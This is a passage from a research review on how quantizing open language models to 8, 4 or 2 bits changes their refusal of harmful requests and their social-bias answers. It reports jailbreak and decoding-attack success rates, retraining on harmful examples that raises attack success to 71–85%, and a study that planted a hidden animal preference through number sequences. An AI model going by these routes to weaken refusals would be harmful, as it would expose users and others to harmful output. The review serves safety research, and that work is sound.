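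On nine multiple-choice tests, the researchers took the option with the highest average token probability as the model's answer and measured uncertainty by the entropy across all the options. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change after quantization as confident ones. On BBQ, a set of questions that don't give enough information to answer, 21% of the most uncertain answers changed, compared with 6% of the most confident. On SocialStigmaQA, where the models chose "can't tell" with near certainty, fewer than 1% of answers changed.

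Up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased even on tests where the overall score did not change significantly. The flips often cancelled out, with about as many answers becoming biased as unbiased.

Larger models had no consistent advantage in the study by Hua and colleagues, which counted how often a model's overall bias scores changed significantly. Within Qwen2.5, the share of scores that changed did not fall steadily with size. It did differ between models of similar size, at about 2% for Qwen2 7B, 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Ministral 8B. The results for reward models may differ partly because Shewale and colleagues counted individual flips instead of changes in overall scores. But larger chat models might also be no more certain about these questions than smaller ones.

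### Changing uncertainty before quantization

Uncertainty and flipping could be correlated because some hard questions also happen to produce large rounding errors. To test whether uncertainty itself matters, Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on half of a set of 5,322 BBQ questions. They trained one version with SimPO, a preference-optimization method related to DPO, to favour the "can't be determined" answer over the stereotyped one, and another to be as undecided as possible between the two. They then quantized both models to 4 bits with round-to-nearest and tested them on the other half of the questions.

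Answers flipped more often in the models with greater uncertainty, and the effect grew with the size of the change. In the abstract of the conference version, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua and colleagues call this causal evidence. They are more cautious in the longer paper, where they acknowledge that the training may have changed other properties of the model and leave establishing a full causal link to future work. For instance, training changes the weights, so it may have changed the rounding error as well as the margins. The experiment also covers only one very small model.

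The result is still directly relevant to refusal, because SimPO is a form of alignment training and "can't be determined" is a way of declining to answer. The experiment shows that preference training can make a given model more likely to keep giving this kind of answer after 4-bit quantization.

The flip rates don't apply to refusal, because most answers on several of the bias tests were already close to a tie, whereas developers train models to refuse blunt harmful requests decisively. Such requests are probably better compared with the near-certain answers on SocialStigmaQA, and ambiguous requests with the uncertain answers on BBQ. Hua and colleagues also compared fixed answers, while a model that refuses writes its own reply, so a change in a single early token can matter more.

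Refusal flips are also less likely to cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and quantization flips one decision in five, regardless of direction. The model loses 19 refusals and gains one. Bias scores can stay level under the same amount of flipping because their errors were more evenly balanced to begin with.

### How developers trained the four families

If alignment training explains the differences between families, refusal loss should vary with how developers trained their models. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI and Google describe this training in technical reports and model cards, some in more detail than others. The table covers the main models in the quantization experiments.

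| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Further training | Published safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Safety examples and a separate reward model for safety |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, in several rounds | DPO in each round | Harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes in both stages |
| Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Yes, in several rounds | DPO in each round | Similar to Llama 3.1 |
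| Qwen2.5 | Yes, over a million examples | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Harmlessness among the criteria for rewards |
| Qwen3-1.7B and 4B | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | Distillation continued on the small model's own replies | No separate safety stage described |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Yes, on public instruction data in the first version | None described | Model card notes the lack of moderation mechanisms |
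| Gemma-7B and Gemma 2 | Yes | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Unsafe examples filtered from synthetic data |
| Gemma-3-1B | Distillation from a larger model | Reinforcement learning | Reducing harmfulness among the aims |

We can't use this table to compare DPO with reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 differ in their final training method, but also in their safety data, pretrained weights and developer. Mistral-7B-Instruct's developer describes neither a preference stage nor dedicated safety data, so a difference between Mistral and the Llama models could come from either. The amount and quality of safety data could easily matter more than the algorithm, and developers rarely publish enough about their safety data to compare it.

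Alignment training can also differ between sizes in one family. Meta reported that Llama 3 8B needed a higher share of safety data than the 70B model to reach comparable safety. The small Qwen3 models were distilled from larger ones instead of going through the full training process. Comparing two sizes therefore partly means comparing two alignment procedures, even when the developer uses the same name for both procedures.

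Mistral has less documented safety training than Llama, Qwen2.5 or Gemma, so under this explanation it should have the narrowest margins of the four and lose the most refusal. The evidence partly supports this. Among the three larger models that Li and colleagues quantized with NF4, Mistral had the most changed labels. With a 4-bit cache, it gained almost as many refusals as it lost, which suggests that many of its margins were near zero but also means that its net loss was small. In Kharinaev and colleagues' results, Mistral's safe replies fell less than Llama's under AWQ. Narrow margins seem to explain Mistral's unstable decisions better than its overall refusal loss.

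SmolLM3-3B fits the prediction better. It was the most compliant model that Prasad and Pal tested, and it lost the most refusal under 4-bit AWQ. However, its weights may also be unusually sensitive to rounding.

### Attack success at 8 and 4 bits

*Q-resafe* compares Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct at 8 and 4 bits. Both models had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper tests four quantization methods: AWQ, which makes no other change to the model, and AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, which the researchers combined with retraining. For the results below, they retrained on ten harmless conversations. The table gives attack success in percent.

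| Model | Method | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | AWQ, altered sampling | 29.8 | 39.1 | 42.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | AQLM | 0.3 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | LLM-QAT | 0.3 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | QLoRA | 0.3 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ, altered sampling | 9.4 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-7B | AQLM | 9.2 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| Gemma-7B | LLM-QAT | 9.2 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Gemma-7B | QLoRA | 9.2 | 37.1 | 39.4 |

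The AWQ rows have a different baseline because the researchers tested those builds with a decoding attack, which changes the sampling settings to make harmful replies more likely. Against this baseline, 4-bit AWQ raised attack success by 12.6 points in Llama and 8.5 in Gemma. In log-odds, however, the rise was larger in Gemma (0.74) than in Llama (0.55).

In the two baselines, Llama complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but 29.8% under altered sampling, while Gemma's rate hardly changed, from 9.2% to 9.4%. Llama therefore refused more often by default, but its refusals seem to have been easier to overturn. Narrower margins on many prompts would produce this pattern, although differences in the prompts or system prompts could also account for part of the gap.

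Rounding probably did not cause most of the losses in the table; retraining is a more likely cause. With the same range of weights, the step at 8 bits is one-seventeenth of the step at 4 bits, so the error variance is about 290 times smaller. Yet in the three methods that involve retraining, the rise in attack success at 8 bits was already 80% to 99% of the rise at 4 bits. When the researchers retrained on ten harmful examples instead of the harmless conversations, attack success for the 4-bit Llama builds reached 71% to 85%.

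Retraining can't explain the AWQ results, where at least two-thirds of the rise also appeared at 8 bits. These numbers need some caution because the paper gives two figures for Gemma's 8-bit build, 15.1% in the text and 17.7% in the results table. A difference in how the researchers ran the original and quantized models would explain a rise at both bit widths, but they don't report checking for one.

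### What repairing a quantized model implies

*Q-resafe* also introduces a method of the same name for restoring refusal. The method uses the original model to help build a set of preferred and rejected replies, then trains the quantized model on them with DPO. It updates only the weights scored as important for safety, to change the rest of the model as little as possible. The paper reports that this restores the quantized models' safety to a level similar to that of the originals.

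If so, a quantized model with enough capacity to answer ordinary questions can also have enough to represent refusal. DPO raises the probability of refusing relative to complying, so repairing the model with DPO should widen refusal margins directly, as the alignment explanation suggests.

But a successful repair doesn't show that narrow margins caused the loss of refusal, because further training could also compensate for damage from outliers, or for refusal that weakened during the retraining that accompanied three of the four quantization methods. The researchers would need to measure margins in the original model, show that the narrow ones flipped, and show that the repair widened those same margins.

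### Keeping the base model and changing its alignment

A better test would align copies of one pretrained model in different ways and quantize them all with the same method. Hua and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it measured bias and varied the training of an existing chat model.

Other studies have done parts of this without quantization. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measured the margin between a refusal and a helpful reply as

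m = log p(refusal | prompt) − log p(helpful reply | prompt).

The study compared standard supervised fine-tuning with a version that constrains how training changes the model's refusal-related activations, using the same data and settings. On harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the constrained version reportedly reduced the refusal margin more than standard fine-tuning did. The training method can therefore affect margins even when the data stay the same. A developer who narrows margins to reduce unnecessary refusals could also make necessary refusals easier for rounding to flip, unless the training separates harmless prompts from harmful ones.

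In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added normally distributed noise to the activations of several open models, including Llama and Gemma. Harmful output increased significantly, and deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection. This is evidence against the simple explanation that more thorough alignment always helps. It may still be consistent with the margin model, because training can teach a model to keep refusing later in its reply without making its first refusing token any more likely. Noise in the activations may also affect a model differently from errors in its weights.

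The models needed to test this explanation directly already exist. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 and published checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Its OLMo 2 series includes checkpoints from the same stages at several sizes. Researchers could quantize each checkpoint to 4, 3 and 2 bits and compare it with the 16-bit version. They could also test Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started from the same pretrained weights as the 8B Tülu 3 but went through Meta's own alignment training.

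If alignment training is the main cause, refusal loss should vary between these checkpoints and follow the margins measured at 16 bits. If size or outliers inherited from pretraining are the main cause, the losses should be similar after adjusting for baseline differences. The researchers would need several builds of each checkpoint, because the rounding error in a single build could push enough narrow margins in one direction to look like an effect of training.

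## The view that each quantized build has its own effect

Size, outliers and alignment training are properties of a model, but experiments measure builds, and most of the comparisons so far used one build for each model and method. A build has one particular pattern of rounding error, and its refusal loss may come from that pattern. Apart from sampling error, the loss in build *j* of model *i* is

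L_ij = μ_i + b_ij,

where μ_i is the model's average loss over many builds at the same bit width, and b_ij is how far this build differs from that average. Size and family can explain only μ. If b is often large, comparing one build of each model reveals little about the models, however many prompts the researchers use.

There is a reason to expect a large b. Ferrara writes the change in a decision margin as a sum over the weights,

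ε = Σ g_k·Δ_k,

where Δ_k is the rounding error in weight *k* and g_k is how fast the margin changes with that weight. Some of these terms raise the margin and others lower it, so two builds with errors of the same size can move it in opposite directions. If the formula is a good approximation, reversing every error should reverse the shift, and halving every error should halve it.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

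Kaya ran this test on refusal with three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main builds were made with mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers, using round-to-nearest quantization at 4 bits in groups of 64 weights. In the "forced start" setting, each model received 562 harmful requests and had to continue a reply whose first few tokens already complied. In the "free start" setting, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. A judge model labelled whether each reply did what the prompt asked, and Kaya compared every build with its 16-bit original on the same prompts.

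The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points.

| Model | Forced start, 8 bits | Forced start, 4 bits | Free start, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two of the 4-bit changes were significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often (from 18.0% to 24.2%), and Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts (from 45.0% to 34.8%). At 8 bits, Llama's free-start compliance fell by 1.3 points, which was not significant.

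The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced each reply. The shift was 19.4 points under these labels, with an interval from 6 to 33. Many replies hit the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to label these as harmless. The shift is in the same direction under both sets of labels, though Kaya was the only annotator.

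The 4-bit build of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5%), so its shift doesn't mean that it got better at recognizing harm. When Kaya supplied a compliant opening for the reply on the same jailbreak prompts, the shift almost disappeared (−1.3 points). Quantization therefore seems to have changed how Llama began its replies, which fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens.

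### Labels that change at 8 bits

Quantization to 8 bits changed many individual labels without any net effect. It barely altered the likelihood the models assigned to ordinary text, but only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3-4B's matched the 16-bit replies token for token. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, about equally in both directions. Rerunning the 16-bit weights of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama reproduced the same text every time, so the rounding caused these changes. According to Kaya, the model is almost equally likely to comply or refuse in many forced-start replies, so a slightly different early token can change the outcome in either direction.

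At 4 bits, the share of changed labels roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Sampling replies at random has a similar effect. Labels differed on 18.9% of prompts between two sampled runs of the 16-bit Llama, and on 19.4% between a 16-bit and a 4-bit run.

Abbas and colleagues saw similar instability when they shuffled their 8-bit batches. Gemma-3-1B was the least stable, with 50 of 520 labels changing. Because labels change so easily, Kaya relies on the net shift.

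### Reversed, shuffled and scaled errors

To find out whether the two shifts came from the particular rounding error or only from its size, Kaya subtracted each original weight matrix from its 4-bit version to get the rounding error E. As expected, adding E back to the 16-bit weights reproduced the 4-bit build to within 1.4 points.

Kaya then made nine more copies with altered errors. One subtracted E instead of adding it. Three shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights. Three replaced E with normally distributed noise, scaled to match the size of the error in each row. The last two used half of E and twice E. All ran at 16 bits, so they differed only in the pattern or scale of the error.

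| Change to the 16-bit weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error, added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
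| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

If Qwen2.5-3B had become more compliant because its refusals were fragile in general, other errors of the same size should have had a similar effect. But the six copies with shuffled or Gaussian errors changed by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama. The actual quantized builds differed from these averages by 5.8 and 9.1 points, both well beyond sampling error.

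Reversing the error changed the sign of both estimated shifts. Neither reversed copy differed significantly from the original model, but each differed clearly from the actual build. Half of that difference estimates the part of the shift that changes sign with the error. The estimate is 4.6 points in Qwen (interval 2.8 to 6.4) and −7.0 in Llama (interval −9.1 to −4.9). The shifts also grew almost in proportion to the size of the error, as the sum over weights predicts. Together, these results are strong evidence that the specific rounding error determined the direction of each shift.

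Perplexity checks may miss changes in compliance. In Llama, the half-size error raised the average loss per token by only 0.005, or about half a percent in perplexity, but compliance had already changed by almost six points.

### Other methods at 4 bits

Kaya also tested builds that other methods had made from the same two models.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
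|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either model, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. Its extra precision can't explain the lack of a significant effect in Qwen, because a round-to-nearest build with the same 5.00 bits per weight still shifted compliance by 4.1 points. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, raised the loss on ordinary text the most in both models but left Qwen's forced-start behaviour almost unchanged. Neither bits per weight nor loss on ordinary text predicted which builds would shift the models' behaviour.

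Llama's results also suggest that the model has a general tendency to refuse more when quantized. All three shuffled copies lowered compliance, by 4.8 points on average, while the Gaussian copies raised it by 2.5. With three copies of each, this gap could be chance. But shuffling keeps the average error of each group and Gaussian noise doesn't, so some relevant feature of real rounding may have survived the shuffle. The MXFP4 error was almost unrelated to the round-to-nearest error, with a cosine similarity of 0.07, yet it moved Llama further in the same direction. The two errors might happen to agree in the small part that affects refusal. Or real quantizers may tend to make this model refuse more, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of the original shift would keep its sign if the error's sign were reversed.

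### A weak link to the refusal direction

Kaya measured how far each model's state at the start of a reply lay along its refusal direction. In Qwen, the actual 4-bit error moved the state away from refusal by 0.80, and the reversed error moved it towards refusal by 0.13. In Llama, the actual error moved the state towards refusal and the reversed error moved it away, each by 0.13, which also fits the model's behaviour.

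But this measurement did not predict which builds would change, so someone choosing a build would still have to test its replies. Across 15 Qwen builds, its correlation with compliance was −0.44 and not significant. MXFP4 and one Gaussian copy moved Qwen's state nearly as far as the 4-bit build did without making Qwen more compliant. Across 14 Llama builds, the correlation was −0.54 and barely significant. Doubling the error caused the largest fall in Llama's compliance but moved the state in the opposite direction from what was expected.

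### The same experiment on a different behaviour

The pattern of the quantization error can also affect behaviour other than refusal. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to prefer pandas. The probability that the trained models named the panda as their favourite animal was 53% to 56%, compared with 17% for controls. Quantizing the trained models to 4 bits with HQQ raised this to 61% to 67%, while NF4 lowered it to 28% to 30%, although the total size of the two methods' errors differed by only about 4%.

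Shuffling the HQQ errors in four ways changed the preference, measured relative to the controls, to between 0.22 and 1.58 times its original strength. Models that had learned the preference from text that stated it openly varied less under the same kinds of change, from 0.64 to 1.19 times. Refusal training also teaches its behavior openly, so refusal may also vary less. Masud and Shefa caution that the openly trained models had also changed less during training, which could itself explain their stability.

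### Builds of the same Llama models in different studies

If each build has its own effect, two studies of the same model could get different results without either being wrong. The Llama 3.2 results look like an example. The table gives refusal loss in percentage points, so a negative number means the build refused more. For Kaya's builds, the loss is measured as the rise in compliance.

| Model | Build | Study | Prompts | Labels | Refusal loss |
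|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | blunt requests | phrases | 0.4 |
| 1B | NF4 | Li and colleagues | harmful prompts | keywords | −11 |
| 1B | AWQ | Kadadekar | blunt requests and jailbreaks | phrases | 61.8 |
| 1B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | blunt requests and jailbreaks | phrases | 68.2 |
| 3B | AWQ | Kadadekar | blunt requests and jailbreaks | phrases | 22.7 |
| 3B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | blunt requests and jailbreaks | phrases | 20.9 |
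| 3B | Round-to-nearest | Kaya | jailbreaks | judge | −10.3 |
| 3B | AWQ | Kaya | jailbreaks | judge | 1.0 |
| 3B | GPTQ | Kaya | jailbreaks | judge | −5.2 |

Much of this disagreement probably has other causes. The 1B model's baseline in the first row was close to the ceiling, which could hide a loss. The labeling method also matters, since the 1B model's losses in Kadadekar's builds were about 24 points lower when measured by a judge model than by phrase matching.

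Software is harder to rule out because Kadadekar ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in different software from their baselines. Small numerical differences between programs can't explain losses this large. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reports that switching programs at 16 bits changed at most 0.67% of decisions in two models that choose among fixed answers, while 4-bit quantization changed 3.5% to 5.8%. Kaya sent identical tokens to two programs and found no significant difference in compliance at 16 bits. But programs can format a prompt differently. *The Noise Floor* cites work by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which the choice of program alone changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

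All eleven of Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds lost refusal as measured by phrase matching, which also counts against individual builds as the main cause. If each build were equally likely to gain or lose refusal, all eleven would move in the same direction only about one time in a thousand. A shared cause is more likely, either the software or a general effect of these methods. Kaya's controlled comparison is therefore much better evidence for build-specific effects than the disagreement between studies is.

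### Why size and family could still matter on average

Kaya's results don't rule out an average effect of size or family. The study covers three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from two developers, and the controls cover only two of them, at 4 bits. Kaya also found the free-start effect on development prompts before confirming it on new ones, and says that six random copies per model give only a rough estimate of how much such errors vary.

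The near-zero averages may also depend on the baselines. The 16-bit Llama complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so lost and gained refusals could largely cancel out. A model that refuses nearly everything has few refusals to gain, so its average loss over many builds could be well above zero. That loss could shrink with size if larger models have smaller errors or wider margins.

Shewale and colleagues model this kind of loss with errors that average to zero across prompts. In their 30 reward-model tests, at least 88.9% of flips were within two standard deviations of a tie. Each of Kaya's builds, however, apparently adds an error in the same direction on many prompts, and these errors roughly cancel only when averaged over builds.

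At 2 bits the errors are several times larger, and the average loss may matter more than the differences between builds. Kaya reports that Park, Kim and Lee found safety failures in 2-bit GGUF builds to be concentrated in the smallest models, which is what a size effect would produce.

Evidence from larger models at 4 bits is inconclusive. Al Hakim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful English prompts and found that its share of safe replies fell by 2.6 points under AWQ and 4.6 points under GPTQ, but the reported standard deviations were about three points.

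### How many builds a comparison needs

Kaya's random copies give a rough estimate of how much builds vary. Their shifts had a standard deviation of about 2 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 5 in Llama-3.2-3B, including some sampling error. If real builds vary as much as the Llama copies, the difference between two models with one build each has a standard error of √2 × 5, or about 7 points, so the 95% interval extends about 14 points either side. The gap of almost nine points between Llama and Mistral under QUIK would fall within that range, but the 22.5-point gap between the two Llama sizes under GPTQ would not.

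With *k* builds of each model, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points requires approximately

k = 15.7·σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between builds. When σ is 5, this gives four builds per model for a difference of ten points and 16 for a difference of five. Researchers should add one or two, because they also have to estimate σ from the builds. If σ is 2, about four builds per model would be enough to detect a five-point difference.

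The builds must also have different rounding errors. Round-to-nearest produces the same build every time with the same settings, so researchers would need to vary the method, the group size or the sample text that GPTQ and AWQ use. Closely related builds provide weaker evidence. Kaya's three round-to-nearest builds of Qwen2.5-3B all shifted in the same direction, by 4.1 to 8.0 points, but two of them shared most of their quantized matrices.

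*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (Hua et al., 2026) lists four 4-bit builds each of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. If refusal rates for builds of the same model have a standard deviation of 5 points, testing these eight builds could reliably detect a difference of about 12 points between the two models. To attribute such a difference to size, researchers would need to find it in several families. At 2 bits, they would first have to measure how much builds of the same model vary.
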